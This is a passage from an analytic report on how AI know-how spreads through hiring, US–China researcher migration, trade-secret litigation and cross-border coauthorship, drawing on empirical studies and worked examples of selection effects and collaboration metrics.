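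Part of this rise could come simply from the market's growth. When few people move, most firms that hire anyone hire only one or two people, and the calculation leaves out firms that hire nobody, so hiring looks more evenly spread than it is. As moves increase, the top tenth's measured share will tend to rise even if the firms are no more unequal than before.

Li and colleagues also estimated whether firms that have hired more people in the past attract more new hires. In their model, a firm that has already made $k$ hires attracts new ones at a rate proportional to $k^{a}$. Doubling past hires doubles this rate if $a$ is 1 and more than doubles it if $a$ is above 1, in which case the leading firms' share of hires tends to grow. The exponent for AI staff was slightly above 1 in the United States and Europe and well above it in Southeast Asia, where doubling past hires multiplied the rate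 by about 2.4.

To find the central firms, they used PageRank, a measure originally designed for ranking web pages:

$$R_i = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_j R_j\,\frac{w_{ji}}{s_j}$$

$N$ is the number of firms, $w_{ji}$ is the number of people who moved from firm $j$ to firm $i$, $s_j$ is the number who left firm $j$ for any other firm, and $d$ is 0.85. A firm scores high if it takes a large share of the people leaving other high-scoring firms. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple had the highest scores in the United States in 2022. In the table, central firms are those with scores in the top tenth of their market. Each cell gives the figure for AI staff, then the figure for everyone else.

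| Market | Central firms still central a year later | Other firms that became central within a year | Exponent $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72.6% vs 90.5% | 3.6% vs 1.1% | 1.046 vs 0.965 |
| Europe | 66.9% vs 91.0% | 4.1% vs 1.2% | 1.035 vs 0.960 |
| Southeast Asia | 32.0% vs 79.8% | 7.4% vs 2.8% | 1.239 vs 0.972 |

AI hiring is becoming more concentrated, but the firms at the center change more often than in the rest of the labor market, so an outsider can still join them by hiring. Some of this turnover is probably noise, though, because in a small network two or three hires can move a firm into or out of the top tenth.

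When a firm's centrality score rose by one standard deviation, its enterprise value (roughly, the value of its shares plus its debt minus its cash) was also about 2.3% higher the next year, after accounting for its assets, its cash and the size of its AI and other workforces. This estimate follows the same firms over time, unlike the sales estimates of Wang and colleagues. Li and colleagues then matched each of 139 firms whose rank had jumped with a similar firm whose rank had not. The firms that jumped were worth about 10% more afterwards than their matches. Their revenue rose too, but the evidence that profits rose was inconclusive.

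Knowledge brought by new staff could produce this pattern, but as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so could a firm's good prospects, which may attract investors and engineers at the same time. The weak result for profits somewhat supports the second explanation, although know-how may also take years to raise profits.

### What job records miss

Both studies define AI workers by keywords. Wang and colleagues' list includes older statistical methods such as random forests and k-means clustering, so many of the people they count as AI workers do ordinary data analysis. Neither study counts someone who trains frontier models but whose profile lists only the title "member of technical staff".

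Neither study observes knowledge. Both look for its effects in sales or company valuations, which depend on many other things.

These studies also largely leave out the firms that matter most for frontier know-how. Li and colleagues cover only listed companies, and Wang and colleagues measure results only for listed companies, so neither study can show what OpenAI or Anthropic gained from the people they hired. Li and colleagues also exclude job moves between their three markets, none of which is China. Their network therefore can't show know-how crossing from one region to another, which is the movement export controls are meant to stop.

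### From universities to firms

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network they had built. The next year Hinton sold a startup from his laboratory to Google, and all three went to work there.

Many others have since made the same move. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US Census Bureau employment data and tracked 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The employment data let them follow researchers who stopped publishing, who disappear from studies based on papers alone. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The share of academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the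 2010s and early 2020s. After 2017, the increase among those under 40 came entirely from moves to firms that were over 20 years old and had more than 1,000 employees.

To find out what the move changes, Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who went to industry with researchers of the same age and field who changed universities in the same year. Both groups were willing to move, so the comparison removes some of the differences between movers and stayers. Three years later, relative to the other group, those who went to industry:

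- wrote about 65% fewer papers a year, and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything at all
- received 530% more patents, though the chance of receiving any patent in a year rose by only 6 percentage points
- earned 63% more.

The pay gap between industry and universities is widest at the top. The best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.9 million in 2021, compared with $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in universities (both in 2015 dollars). These figures exclude unexercised stock options, so the real gap is probably larger.

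Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found that firms look at papers when deciding whom to hire. This is hard to establish because people who write good papers would get good jobs anyway. The study used ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes its referees' ratings for both accepted and rejected papers. Papers with high ratings nearly always get in and papers with low ratings rarely do, but the result for papers in between depends a good deal on which editor handles them. When another conference, NeurIPS, had different editors judge the same papers in 2014, the second editor rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted.

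Miserocchi and colleagues estimated the chance of acceptance, $p$, for about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, using the ratings and each author's background. They then made the rejected group resemble the accepted one by giving each rejected author a weight of $p/(1-p)$. A rejected author who had a 75% chance gets a weight of 3, and one who had a 20% chance gets a weight of 0.25.

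Among authors who weren't already at one of six large technology firms, having a paper accepted raised the chance of working at one by about 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years. For students and postdoctoral researchers, the effect reached 9.4 points after three years. Even after weighting, accepted papers had average ratings 0.38 points higher on a ten-point scale, so better work may account for a little of the effect.

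Anyone can therefore read the know-how in a published paper, and a firm that hires the author also gets what the paper leaves out. But once the author has moved, what they learn later is less likely to be published. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who joined the six firms with others who took tenure-track university jobs. Five years after the move, the output of those who joined the firms had fallen by about 57% relative to the academics', and by 46% for AI papers. They estimate the loss at roughly 1,050 AI papers a year, but caution that some people may publish more just before a move to attract offers, which would exaggerate the drop. The firms do still publish important work, and their researchers became more likely to write highly cited AI papers.

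Hiring the students of leading scientists may also raise productivity at ordinary companies. Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, identified about 2,000 of the most cited AI scientists and traced some 22,000 of their students and postdoctoral researchers in the United States. Firms that hired these researchers were 8% to 13% more productive, and most of these firms were outside big tech. The results are preliminary, and better firms can attract better people, which could explain some of the difference. Still, who trained someone is a more direct sign of what they know than a keyword in their job title.

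As firms publish less of what their researchers learn, outsiders have to rely more on other ways of getting it, most obviously hiring the researchers away.

### Non-compete agreements

A firm can try to keep its know-how by using non-compete agreements to stop employees from leaving for a rival. The best test of whether these agreements work comes from Michigan, which refused to enforce them until 1985, when its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that after the repeal, Michigan's inventors changed employers less often than inventors in states that still did not enforce the agreements. The effect was larger for inventors with firm-specific skills and for those who worked in a narrow technical field.

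The size of the effect varies with the people and the contract. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that executives with non-compete agreements were only about 1.8% less likely to leave in a given year. But delay can be useful even if the person eventually leaves, because AI methods improve so fast that a researcher's knowledge of them would be worth much less after a year away from the field.

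Non-compete agreements mostly don't restrict hiring where it would matter most, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, which doesn't enforce them. These companies could hire other firms' staff as they grew, though they would now like to keep their own. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the state's ban increased job changes in information technology and helped Silicon Valley to form.

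### Trade-secret law

California firms can still sue over trade secrets, which are confidential information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. The law protects the information but doesn't stop the employee from working for a competitor, and it is hard to prove that the employee took the information to the new job.

In the best-known recent case, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI over trade secrets in September 2025, a month after suing one of its own former employees. Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* reports that the complaint concerned eight people who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. xAI accused two of them of taking source code while they were talking to an OpenAI recruiter, but did not allege that the recruiter had told them to.

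Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI amend its complaint. She found that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced the theft or that the employees "used any stolen trade secrets once employed by OpenAI" (NC Lawyers Weekly, 2026). In June she dismissed the amended complaint and didn't let xAI amend it again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new hire to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging the theft of trade secrets.

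The litigator Sarah Tishler, whose comments appear in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v OpenAI Lawsuit*, explained that under the federal statute xAI had to show that OpenAI received and used the secrets. Suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and even downloaded files aren't enough by themselves. A former employer will find this standard hard to meet, because it can check its own logs to see what someone copied before leaving but can't see what they do at their next job.

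The result suggests that trade-secret law probably slows the movement of documents and code between firms much more than the movement of engineers' judgment. A company can identify a copied code repository and sue the person who took it, as xAI did. But if the same engineer only remembers that an approach failed and steers the new team away from it, the old employer has no file to point to and usually nothing to notice.

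### Hiring between frontier labs

The pay that AI companies offer suggests that they expect to gain a lot from the people they hire. Wang and colleagues cite press reports that Meta, competing with OpenAI for staff in 2025, offered leading researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million. That October, Meta laid off about 600 people from its AI division. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that having talented people doesn't by itself give a company new abilities.

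It is hard to tell whether a firm gains know-how by hiring a rival's staff. A lab's next model may be much better after it hires five people from a rival, but the lab will usually also have bought more chips and read the same papers as everyone else in the meantime, and it may have been about to make the improvement anyway. A huge pay offer doesn't show that the person brought know-how either, because the company may be paying for what the person will invent next, for the colleagues who might follow, or to keep the person away from a competitor.

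The judge who dismissed xAI's complaint ruled on what it alleged, so the ruling leaves open whether any know-how reached OpenAI with the eight employees. Some almost certainly did, in the ordinary sense that experienced people bring their experience with them. Only OpenAI's own records could show how much difference it made.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the labs. For example, a study could compare what a team planned to try before a new colleague arrived with what it tried afterwards. The new colleague's most valuable contribution might be to steer the team away from an experiment that would have failed, which would show up as a few weeks saved and a somewhat smaller computing bill.

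## Researchers who move between countries

The studies of hiring leave out the moves that governments worry about most, such as an engineer leaving a lab in California for one in Beijing. There is no official list of these moves, so researchers piece them together from the addresses on people's papers and the résumés they post online.

### Two ways to trace a career

Papers list each author's institution, so a person's papers in date order show roughly where they worked and when. If someone lists Peking University until 2016, Stanford from 2017 to 2020 and Peking University again after that, they probably spent about four years in the United States and then returned to China. OpenAlex, an open catalogue of about 500 million scholarly works, makes it possible to trace researchers this way on a large scale, because it matches each listed address to an institution and groups the papers it attributes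 to one person in a single profile.

This method misses any time abroad that led to no paper, including many jobs at companies that keep their research secret. Names also cause errors, because many Chinese names look the same in the Latin alphabet. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, looked up 900 scientists in China and found that 87 had their work split between several profiles and 72 had no profile. Other profiles mixed the work of people who shared a name. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* warns that a match never proves a tie to an institution, and that errors are especially common for companies and small institutes.

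Résumés take longer to use because someone has to find and read each one, and some people have none online. But they include jobs that produced no papers, and researchers using them rarely mistake one person for another. Résumés seldom give a nationality, so researchers usually treat the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. This rule counts a Chinese citizen who went to college in Michigan as American and a Korean who went to college in Beijing as Chinese.

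Either method requires deciding what counts as being in a country. A visiting student who puts the host university's address on one paper gets a foreign affiliation in OpenAlex, while a study of degrees would leave the visit out. Researchers at Microsoft's lab in Beijing can be counted under either China or the United States.

### A hundred researchers in America

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, used résumés to find out how many leading Chinese researchers had left the country. They started from an earlier study that had picked 175 papers at random from the 1,428 accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2019 and looked up all 675 authors. Of these, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and were working or studying at an American institution.

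By 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and 6 were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. Historically, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term, so this group left at about the usual rate despite visa trouble and official suspicion in the years between.

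The study classed institutions by where they are headquartered, so someone at Microsoft's Beijing lab would count as having stayed in the United States. The number still living there could therefore be a little below 87. The sample is also small, so the true share who went to China could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

Everyone in this group was established enough in 2019 to have a paper at a top conference, so younger researchers may be leaving more often. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) cites an analysis of NeurIPS authors by The Economist, which found that among Chinese researchers with graduate degrees from abroad, 12% had returned to China in 2019 and 28% in 2025. Some of this rise may come from changes in who attends the conference. The Economist points out that America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive labs, while Chinese researchers have stronger reasons to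 present their work. If one of these researchers joins OpenAI and stops publishing, they drop out of the count, which raises the share who have returned.

Recruiters also report more moves from the United States to China. Three headhunting firms said they had helped more than 30 AI researchers make the move within 12 months, up from a handful the year before, according to a Financial Times story relayed by VietNamNet.

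### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose R1 model, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex to trace the careers of the people who wrote the company's first five papers. Zegart and Johnston's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution added two more papers. In the table, the core team means the people who co-wrote every paper, and the percentages are shares of the authors with known affiliations.

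| | 2025 edition | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24.4%) | 80 (29.5%) |
| Five or more years in the US | 9 | 13 |
| Core team only ever at Chinese institutions | 14 of 28 | 10 of 31 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

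In the 2026 data, 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries were in China. The closest earlier figure, reported by Johnston and Zegart in 2025, covers only authors with a US affiliation, nearly 70% of whom were working in China. In the first edition, 31 of the 49 authors with a US affiliation had it for just one year, which in some cases could mean a single paper written during a visit.

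The main finding, that over half of the authors had worked or studied only in China, barely changed in the update. But 85 of the 356 authors in the update have no known affiliation. If all of them had spent their whole careers in China, the share would be 65%, and if none had, it would be 41%. The true share is probably closer to 65%. In the first edition, the authors without known affiliations had published very little and were probably junior, and most people who start their careers at a Chinese company have studied in China.

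A bigger problem is that some of the profiles probably combine more than one person. The American institutions in the 2025 data include Pfizer, Amgen and Boston Children's Hospital, which are unlikely places for people who build language models to have worked. Zegart and Johnston list Zhenda Xie, a member of the core team, as having spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, an optics society. Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation*, searched for Xie's biography and found an education entirely in China and an internship at Microsoft's Asian research lab. Two others, Bingxuan Wang and Peiyi Wang, are listed in the Hoover data as having moved to the United States and stayed, although both co-wrote all five papers.

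The core team's figures also changed suspiciously. Both editions count 31 people who worked on every paper, five papers in the first edition and seven in the second. Anyone who worked on all seven also worked on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people. Yet the number who had only ever been at Chinese institutions fell from 14 to 10. Four people are unlikely to have taken jobs abroad while writing DeepSeek's papers, so the change probably came from the database.

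When OpenAlex merges the records of two people, a researcher who never left China can appear to have worked abroad and be credited with someone else's citations. This could help explain why the 80 authors with US affiliations look like the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations each. OpenAlex would also miss time abroad that produced no papers, but Allen's search suggests that merged records are the bigger problem. Allen looked into the education of 31 people, who were either core contributors to the papers or had left the company, and found it for 22. Only two had degrees from outside China, one from Australia and one from the United States. All the core contributors to R1 whom Allen could trace had earned their degrees in China.

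### How both findings can be true

Sheehan and Zhuang found that about nine in ten Chinese researchers in the United States stay at American institutions, while the Hoover data show that most DeepSeek authors who have moved between countries are in China. Both can be true because the first study started with people who were in the United States and the second with people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers.

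One population can produce both, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10,000 AI researchers took their first degrees in China and 4,000 of them then went to the United States. Suppose also that some of the 10,000 later work on one Chinese firm's papers.

| Career | Researchers | Authors of the firm's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never left China | 6,000 | 40 |
| Went to the US and returned | 500 | 24 |
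| Went to the US and are still there | 3,500 | 10 |

A study that follows the 4,000 who went to the United States will find that 87.5% are still there. A study of the firm's 74 authors will find that 54% never left China and that, of the 34 who did leave, 24 (71%) are now back. The ratio of authors who returned to authors who stayed in the United States is

$$\frac{24}{10} = \frac{500}{3{,}500} \times \frac{24/500}{10/3{,}500} = \frac{1}{7} \times 16.8 = 2.4$$

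For every researcher who has returned to China, seven have stayed in America. But a Chinese firm mostly hires people who are in China, so a returnee is 16.8 times as likely as someone still in America to be an author on its papers. This is a selection effect, because how people entered the sample depends on what the study is meant to measure.

We therefore can't work out how many emigrants go home from the author lists on a firm's papers. The same 71% would appear if half of the 4,000 had returned and returnees were only 2.4 times as likely to write for the firm as those who stayed abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang's method has a different limitation, because it leaves out the 6,000 people who never went abroad.

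America's share of the world's researchers can also fall without anyone leaving. In the example, 35% of the 10,000 work in the United States. If another 4,000 people graduate in China and stay there, that share falls to 25%. Something similar seems to be happening among top AI researchers. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports on a Carnegie China study in which China's share of them rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the United States' share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. The study attributes China's rise to more researchers choosing to stay and work there. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* adds that nearly 70% of researchers with Chinese first degrees were in China in 2025, more than double the share in 2019.

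Fewer students may be applying to go abroad. A staff member at Tsinghua University in Beijing estimated that about 20% of its engineering graduates now apply for doctorates in the United States, down from 50% before the pandemic, according to VietNamNet.

### Do returnees bring methods home?

*China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, describes a working paper with the largest count of returning scientists. The number who returned to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Nearly 10,000 returned over that period, more than half from the United States. The count covers general science journals and elite journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences, so it is limited evidence about AI researchers in particular.

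Some of the increase may come from how returnees are counted. A scientist counts as a returnee if they have a Chinese name and their address changes from another country to China, so an American with Chinese parents who takes a job in Shanghai counts too. The move is also counted only if the scientist publishes in these journals from China. In 2003 only 4% of the journals' papers had an author based in China, compared with 27% in 2022, so the early figures probably miss many people who went home and then published in other journals. Still, that is unlikely to account for a 45-fold rise.

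The working paper also followed scientists in China who already had coauthors abroad and then wrote a paper with a returnee for the first time. A score based on citations to their work rose by about 8% that year and was about 15% higher three years later. These scientists already had foreign partners, so international collaboration in general probably doesn't explain the gain.

But returnees may help their colleagues by teaching methods, introducing contacts abroad, or explaining what the editors of a leading journal want, and only the first would help anyone train a model. Scientists who were already improving may also have found it easier to attract a returnee as a partner. The gains were mostly in chemistry and physics and were weak or absent in the life sciences, so any guess about their size in AI would be unreliable.

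A returnee's own success isn't good evidence of imported know-how either. Young Thousand Talents, a Chinese government program, recruits early-career scientists from abroad. Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program* describes a study that matched each recruit with a similar scientist who had stayed overseas. Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* reports that, after settling in China, the recruits were 27% more productive than scientists abroad with Chinese surnames. The study linked the gain to the better access to funding and larger teams that recruits had in China.

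There is little systematic evidence for AI, but some individual cases are striking. Of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China, two founded startups, two became leaders at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and was the lead author of widely cited papers there. Yang returned in 2023 to start Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best open-weight models.

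More recent returnees have come straight from frontier labs. According to Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*, Wu Yonghui, who helped develop Gemini at Google, now heads research at the AI arm of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and the former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu is chief AI scientist at Tencent. Liu adds that Zhou Hao, who led reinforcement learning for Gemini, joined Alibaba in January 2026.

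These moves probably transfer more know-how than the far more numerous returns from universities. A doctoral student mostly learns methods that are already public or soon will be, while someone who led part of Gemini's training knows which unpublished approaches worked and which failed. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a research and cultural organization, says that returning researchers bring tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which research questions are most useful. Nobody has measured how much difference this makes to the companies that hire them. Tencent has said that work on its Hunyuan models increased markedly after Yao arrived, but the company probably also put more money into the project after hiring such a famous scientist.

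*Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2024) argues that news coverage of senior scientists who move to China tends to explain why they left but rarely addresses how much the host country lost.

### What a home-trained team implies

DeepSeek shows that a team can reach the frontier, or come very near it, even if few of its members have worked in another country. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that nobody on the team behind the V2 model had returned from overseas. Allen's search suggests that this is nearly true of the company's leading researchers. Even if some of the foreign careers in the Hoover data are real, the data show that most of DeepSeek's authors built their careers in China.

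However, the share of a team that trained abroad poorly measures how much of its know-how came from abroad. Hugging Face estimates that two or three experienced people can now run the main training of a large model. If so, a few well-placed returnees could supply most of the know-how a team of 200 needs. The author list also includes people who annotated data or handled business and legal compliance, whose place of study hardly matters here.

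The 49 authors with US affiliations in the 2025 edition were linked to 65 American institutions, mostly universities. Google is on the list, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta aren't. There is no sign that DeepSeek depended on people from America's frontier labs, though this isn't conclusive, because the search could have missed jobs at those three companies that led to no publications.

DeepSeek could have learned in other ways. Its engineers could read the same papers and open code as everyone else, and American companies have accused Chinese ones of copying the outputs of their models. DeepSeek's team also had a lot of practice. The company published five papers between January 2024 and January 2025, each describing new models. In the fourth, on V3, it wrote that the training run had needed no rollbacks, meaning the team never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model. Hugging Face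 had to restart training on its much smaller SmolLM3. An experienced team would probably have fewer such failures, and DeepSeek's could have gained much of its experience on its own earlier models.

Moonshot and DeepSeek have both built leading open-weight models, though Moonshot's founder trained in America and most of DeepSeek's team trained in China. Training abroad therefore looks like a good and probably fast way to acquire know-how, but no longer an essential one. It may have been more important a generation ago, when China had fewer people who could teach the subject.

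Even so, Allen's findings on who taught DeepSeek's researchers only partly support the idea that their know-how came from an earlier generation of returnees. Of the 13 advisers whose backgrounds Allen found, eight had earned all their degrees in China. Four of the 13 worked or had worked for Microsoft's research division, three of them at its Asian lab. A student there could learn from an American company's researchers without leaving China, and that learning would not show up in a count of people who crossed a border.

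## Joint research across borders

Researchers can also pass on know-how without changing jobs or leaving home. When a student in Beijing and a professor in California write a paper together, they typically share a code repository and talk every week for months before they publish anything. Besides the finished paper that readers get, the coauthors have code that runs, a record of the experiments that failed, and some idea of why the other person chose one experiment over another.

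Knowledge of what failed may be the most useful thing a coauthor gains. A paper on a new training method reports the settings that worked, but the researchers also know about the ten that didn't, and how bad the results looked before they gave up on them. The Glasgow physicists picked up that sort of judgment in about three weeks with their Moscow colleague, and a coauthor on a year-long project has many more chances to learn it.

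Studies of joint research usually count the papers whose authors list addresses in two countries. These counts are easy to make but only loosely related to how much anyone learned. Coauthors may talk every day or never meet. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, point to a computer vision paper with 100 authors, which summarized a set of competitions and listed the people who had taken part. A professor with posts in Shanghai and Boston can write a paper alone and have it counted as joint. The count also misses teams that work together for a year but publish nothing, and it doesn't show who taught whom.

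### Do joint papers do better?

AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, studied 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. They took the papers from Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of scholarly work, and assigned each one to the country of its last author, who typically runs the laboratory where most of the research took place. They counted a paper as American-led work with China if its last author was in the United States and at least one coauthor was in China, and they defined Chinese-led work with the United States in the same way. A paper led from Canada with one American and one Chinese coauthor fell into neither group.

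Joint papers had larger teams than other papers, and the Chinese-led ones came more often from top institutions. Both could attract citations even if working across the border made no difference. AlShebli and colleagues therefore compared joint papers only with papers that had the same lead country, publication year, team size and last author's institution, but no coauthor from the other country. If $\bar c_J$ is the average number of citations that joint papers received in their first two years and $\bar c_M$ is the average for the matched papers, the gain is

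$$G = \frac{\bar c_J - \bar c_M}{\bar c_M}$$

For example, if five-author papers led from Tsinghua University in 2018 averaged 12 citations with an American coauthor and 10 without, the gain would be 20%.

Throughout the period, Chinese-led papers with American coauthors did better than the papers they were matched with. American-led papers got no measurable benefit from Chinese coauthors in the 2000s, but a clear one in the last five years of the data. The gain was larger in AI than in seven other fields of computer science, such as databases and computer security.

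Stronger researchers may find it easier to attract foreign partners, which could explain the gain. Matching by institution doesn't rule this out, since a famous professor and an obscure one can work in the same department. So AlShebli and colleagues also compared joint papers with other papers by the same last author, and the gain remained. It also remained when they counted only joint papers with the first author in one country and the last author in the other, which removes most papers on which the foreign coauthor did very little.

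These checks make it unlikely that the gain comes only from better laboratory heads. But a head may save the most promising projects for foreign partners, or send the best student abroad to work on them. The matching also didn't account for the quality of the other coauthors. If a Tsinghua professor replaces a coauthor at a minor Chinese university with one at Stanford, the paper may improve because the new coauthor is a better scientist, and an equally good scientist at Peking University might have helped just as much.

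Joint papers may also get more citations because their authors have colleagues in two countries. AlShebli and colleagues tried to correct for this by excluding citations from the country that led the paper. For an American-led paper, however, that still counts citations from China, where the Chinese coauthor's colleagues are. Joint papers also appeared more often at five top AI conferences, where reviewers don't see the authors' names, which is better evidence that the work itself was stronger. But this comparison used no matching, and strong teams probably submit to those conferences more often.

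Chinese-led papers did better with partners in India, South Korea, Australia, Britain or Canada than with partners in the United States. This is hard to explain if American know-how was the main source of the gain. The United States produced 43.9% of the most cited 1% of AI papers in this period, so its researchers should have had the most to teach. Chinese scientists may have been choosier about partners in countries where they had fewer contacts. In any case, selection probably explains a good part of the gain.

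Even if collaboration caused the entire gain, this wouldn't show that either side kept any know-how. To find out, researchers would have to track the work each partner later did without the other, much as the study of returning Chinese scientists tracked their coauthors.

### Joint work follows people who move

AlShebli and colleagues also found that among AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China, 54% of later papers had a coauthor in the United States, compared with 3% for scientists in China with similar careers who had not made the move. In the other direction, 42% of the papers by scientists who had moved from China to the United States had a coauthor in China, compared with 1.5% for similar scientists who had not moved.

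Some of these papers must describe work that began before the move. That can't explain much of what happened later, though. Ten years after moving to China, scientists still had American coauthors on about 36% of their papers, down from 57% just after the move. For those who had gone to the United States, the share with coauthors in China rose from 45% to 51% over the same period. Like the inventors whom people in their old cities went on citing, these scientists kept their ties after they left. (As with DeepSeek's authors, merged records of people who share a name may inflate the figures.)

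If joint research depends this much on migration, a fall in migration should reduce it years later. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. Those who didn't move won't form the ties that would have led to joint papers in the 2030s, and today's counts show hardly any of that loss.

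### A split from 2022

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in the journal *Science and Public Policy* that the split has already begun. They mapped international collaboration in 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025, using the Web of Science database, and divided the period into four phases:

- 2000–2009: Western countries lead a network with one center.
- 2010–2016: China rises and becomes a second center.
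- 2017–2021: Collaboration peaks while political tension grows.
- 2022–2025: The network splits into rival blocs.

China publishes the most, but the United States still has the more influential position in the research collaboration network. Zhang and colleagues argue that political decisions and industrial strategy increasingly shape who works with whom.

A count by the magazine WIRED, published in January 2026, seems to show the opposite. At the 2025 NeurIPS conference, 141 of 5,290 papers had authors from both American and Chinese institutions. A year earlier, the figure was 134 of 4,497. The number of joint papers therefore rose by 5%. But the conference grew by 18%, so their share fell:

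$$\frac{134}{4{,}497} = 2.98\% \qquad\qquad \frac{141}{5{,}290} = 2.67\%$$

The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026), which reported on the analysis, gave the share as about 3%, which is the rounded figure for both years. Joint papers would have needed to reach 158 to keep pace with the conference's growth, and they fell 17 short. Chance alone would produce a change in the share at least this large about one time in three. The count is therefore good evidence that joint work continues, but very weak evidence of whether it is becoming more or less common.

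NeurIPS may also be an unreliable guide to trends from now on. In March 2026 its organizers briefly barred institutions under US sanctions. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the resulting boycott calls and funding cuts in China outlasted the ban.

### Counts and shares

Much of the disagreement about whether collaboration is shrinking comes from comparing the number of joint papers with their share of all papers. China's research output has grown so fast that the number often rises while the share falls. Scientific American reports an analysis of all fields in which 26.6% of China's papers, or roughly 110,000, had a foreign coauthor in 2018. By 2023 the share had fallen by 7.2 percentage points, but China's total had almost doubled to 759,000 papers. That works out at about 147,000 papers with a foreign coauthor, about a third more than in 2018.

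A share also depends on whose papers go in the denominator. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, found that American AI papers were increasingly likely to have Chinese coauthors, in data running to 2021. Chinese AI papers had become slightly less likely to have American coauthors since 2017. Let $J$ be the number of joint papers, $U$ the number of American papers and $C$ the number of Chinese ones. Then

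$$\frac{J}{C} = \frac{J}{U} \times \frac{U}{C}$$

As China publishes more relative to the United States, $U/C$ falls, and it can pull $J/C$ down even while $J/U$ rises.

ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* handles the problem by using both countries' output. ASPI, an Australian think tank, divides the amount of joint work by the geometric mean of the two totals, which gives a measure called collaboration intensity:

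$$I = \frac{J}{\sqrt{U \times C}}$$

In the table, invented numbers show how the four measures can disagree.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| American papers | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Chinese papers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Joint papers | 100 | 150 |
| Joint share of American papers | 10% | 12.5% |
| Joint share of Chinese papers | 10% | 7.5% |
| Collaboration intensity | 10% | 9.7% |

The table shows collaboration growing by half when measured by the number of joint papers, but declining when measured by their share of each country's output. The number of joint papers is the better starting point for judging how much know-how might be crossing the border, because each project is a chance to learn regardless of how many other papers the two countries publish. The shares are better for judging how much either country depends on the other, since a Chinese laboratory that can find ten good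 partners at home loses less when an American one drops out.

ASPI's figures cover more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies, of which AI is only one part. In that data, both the amount and the intensity of US-China joint research have fallen since 2019. In 2016 nearly half of China's international collaborations included American scientists, and now slightly more than a quarter do. ASPI also gives a paper less weight when it has co-authors from other countries, while WIRED counts every joint paper equally.

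### Less than chance would predict

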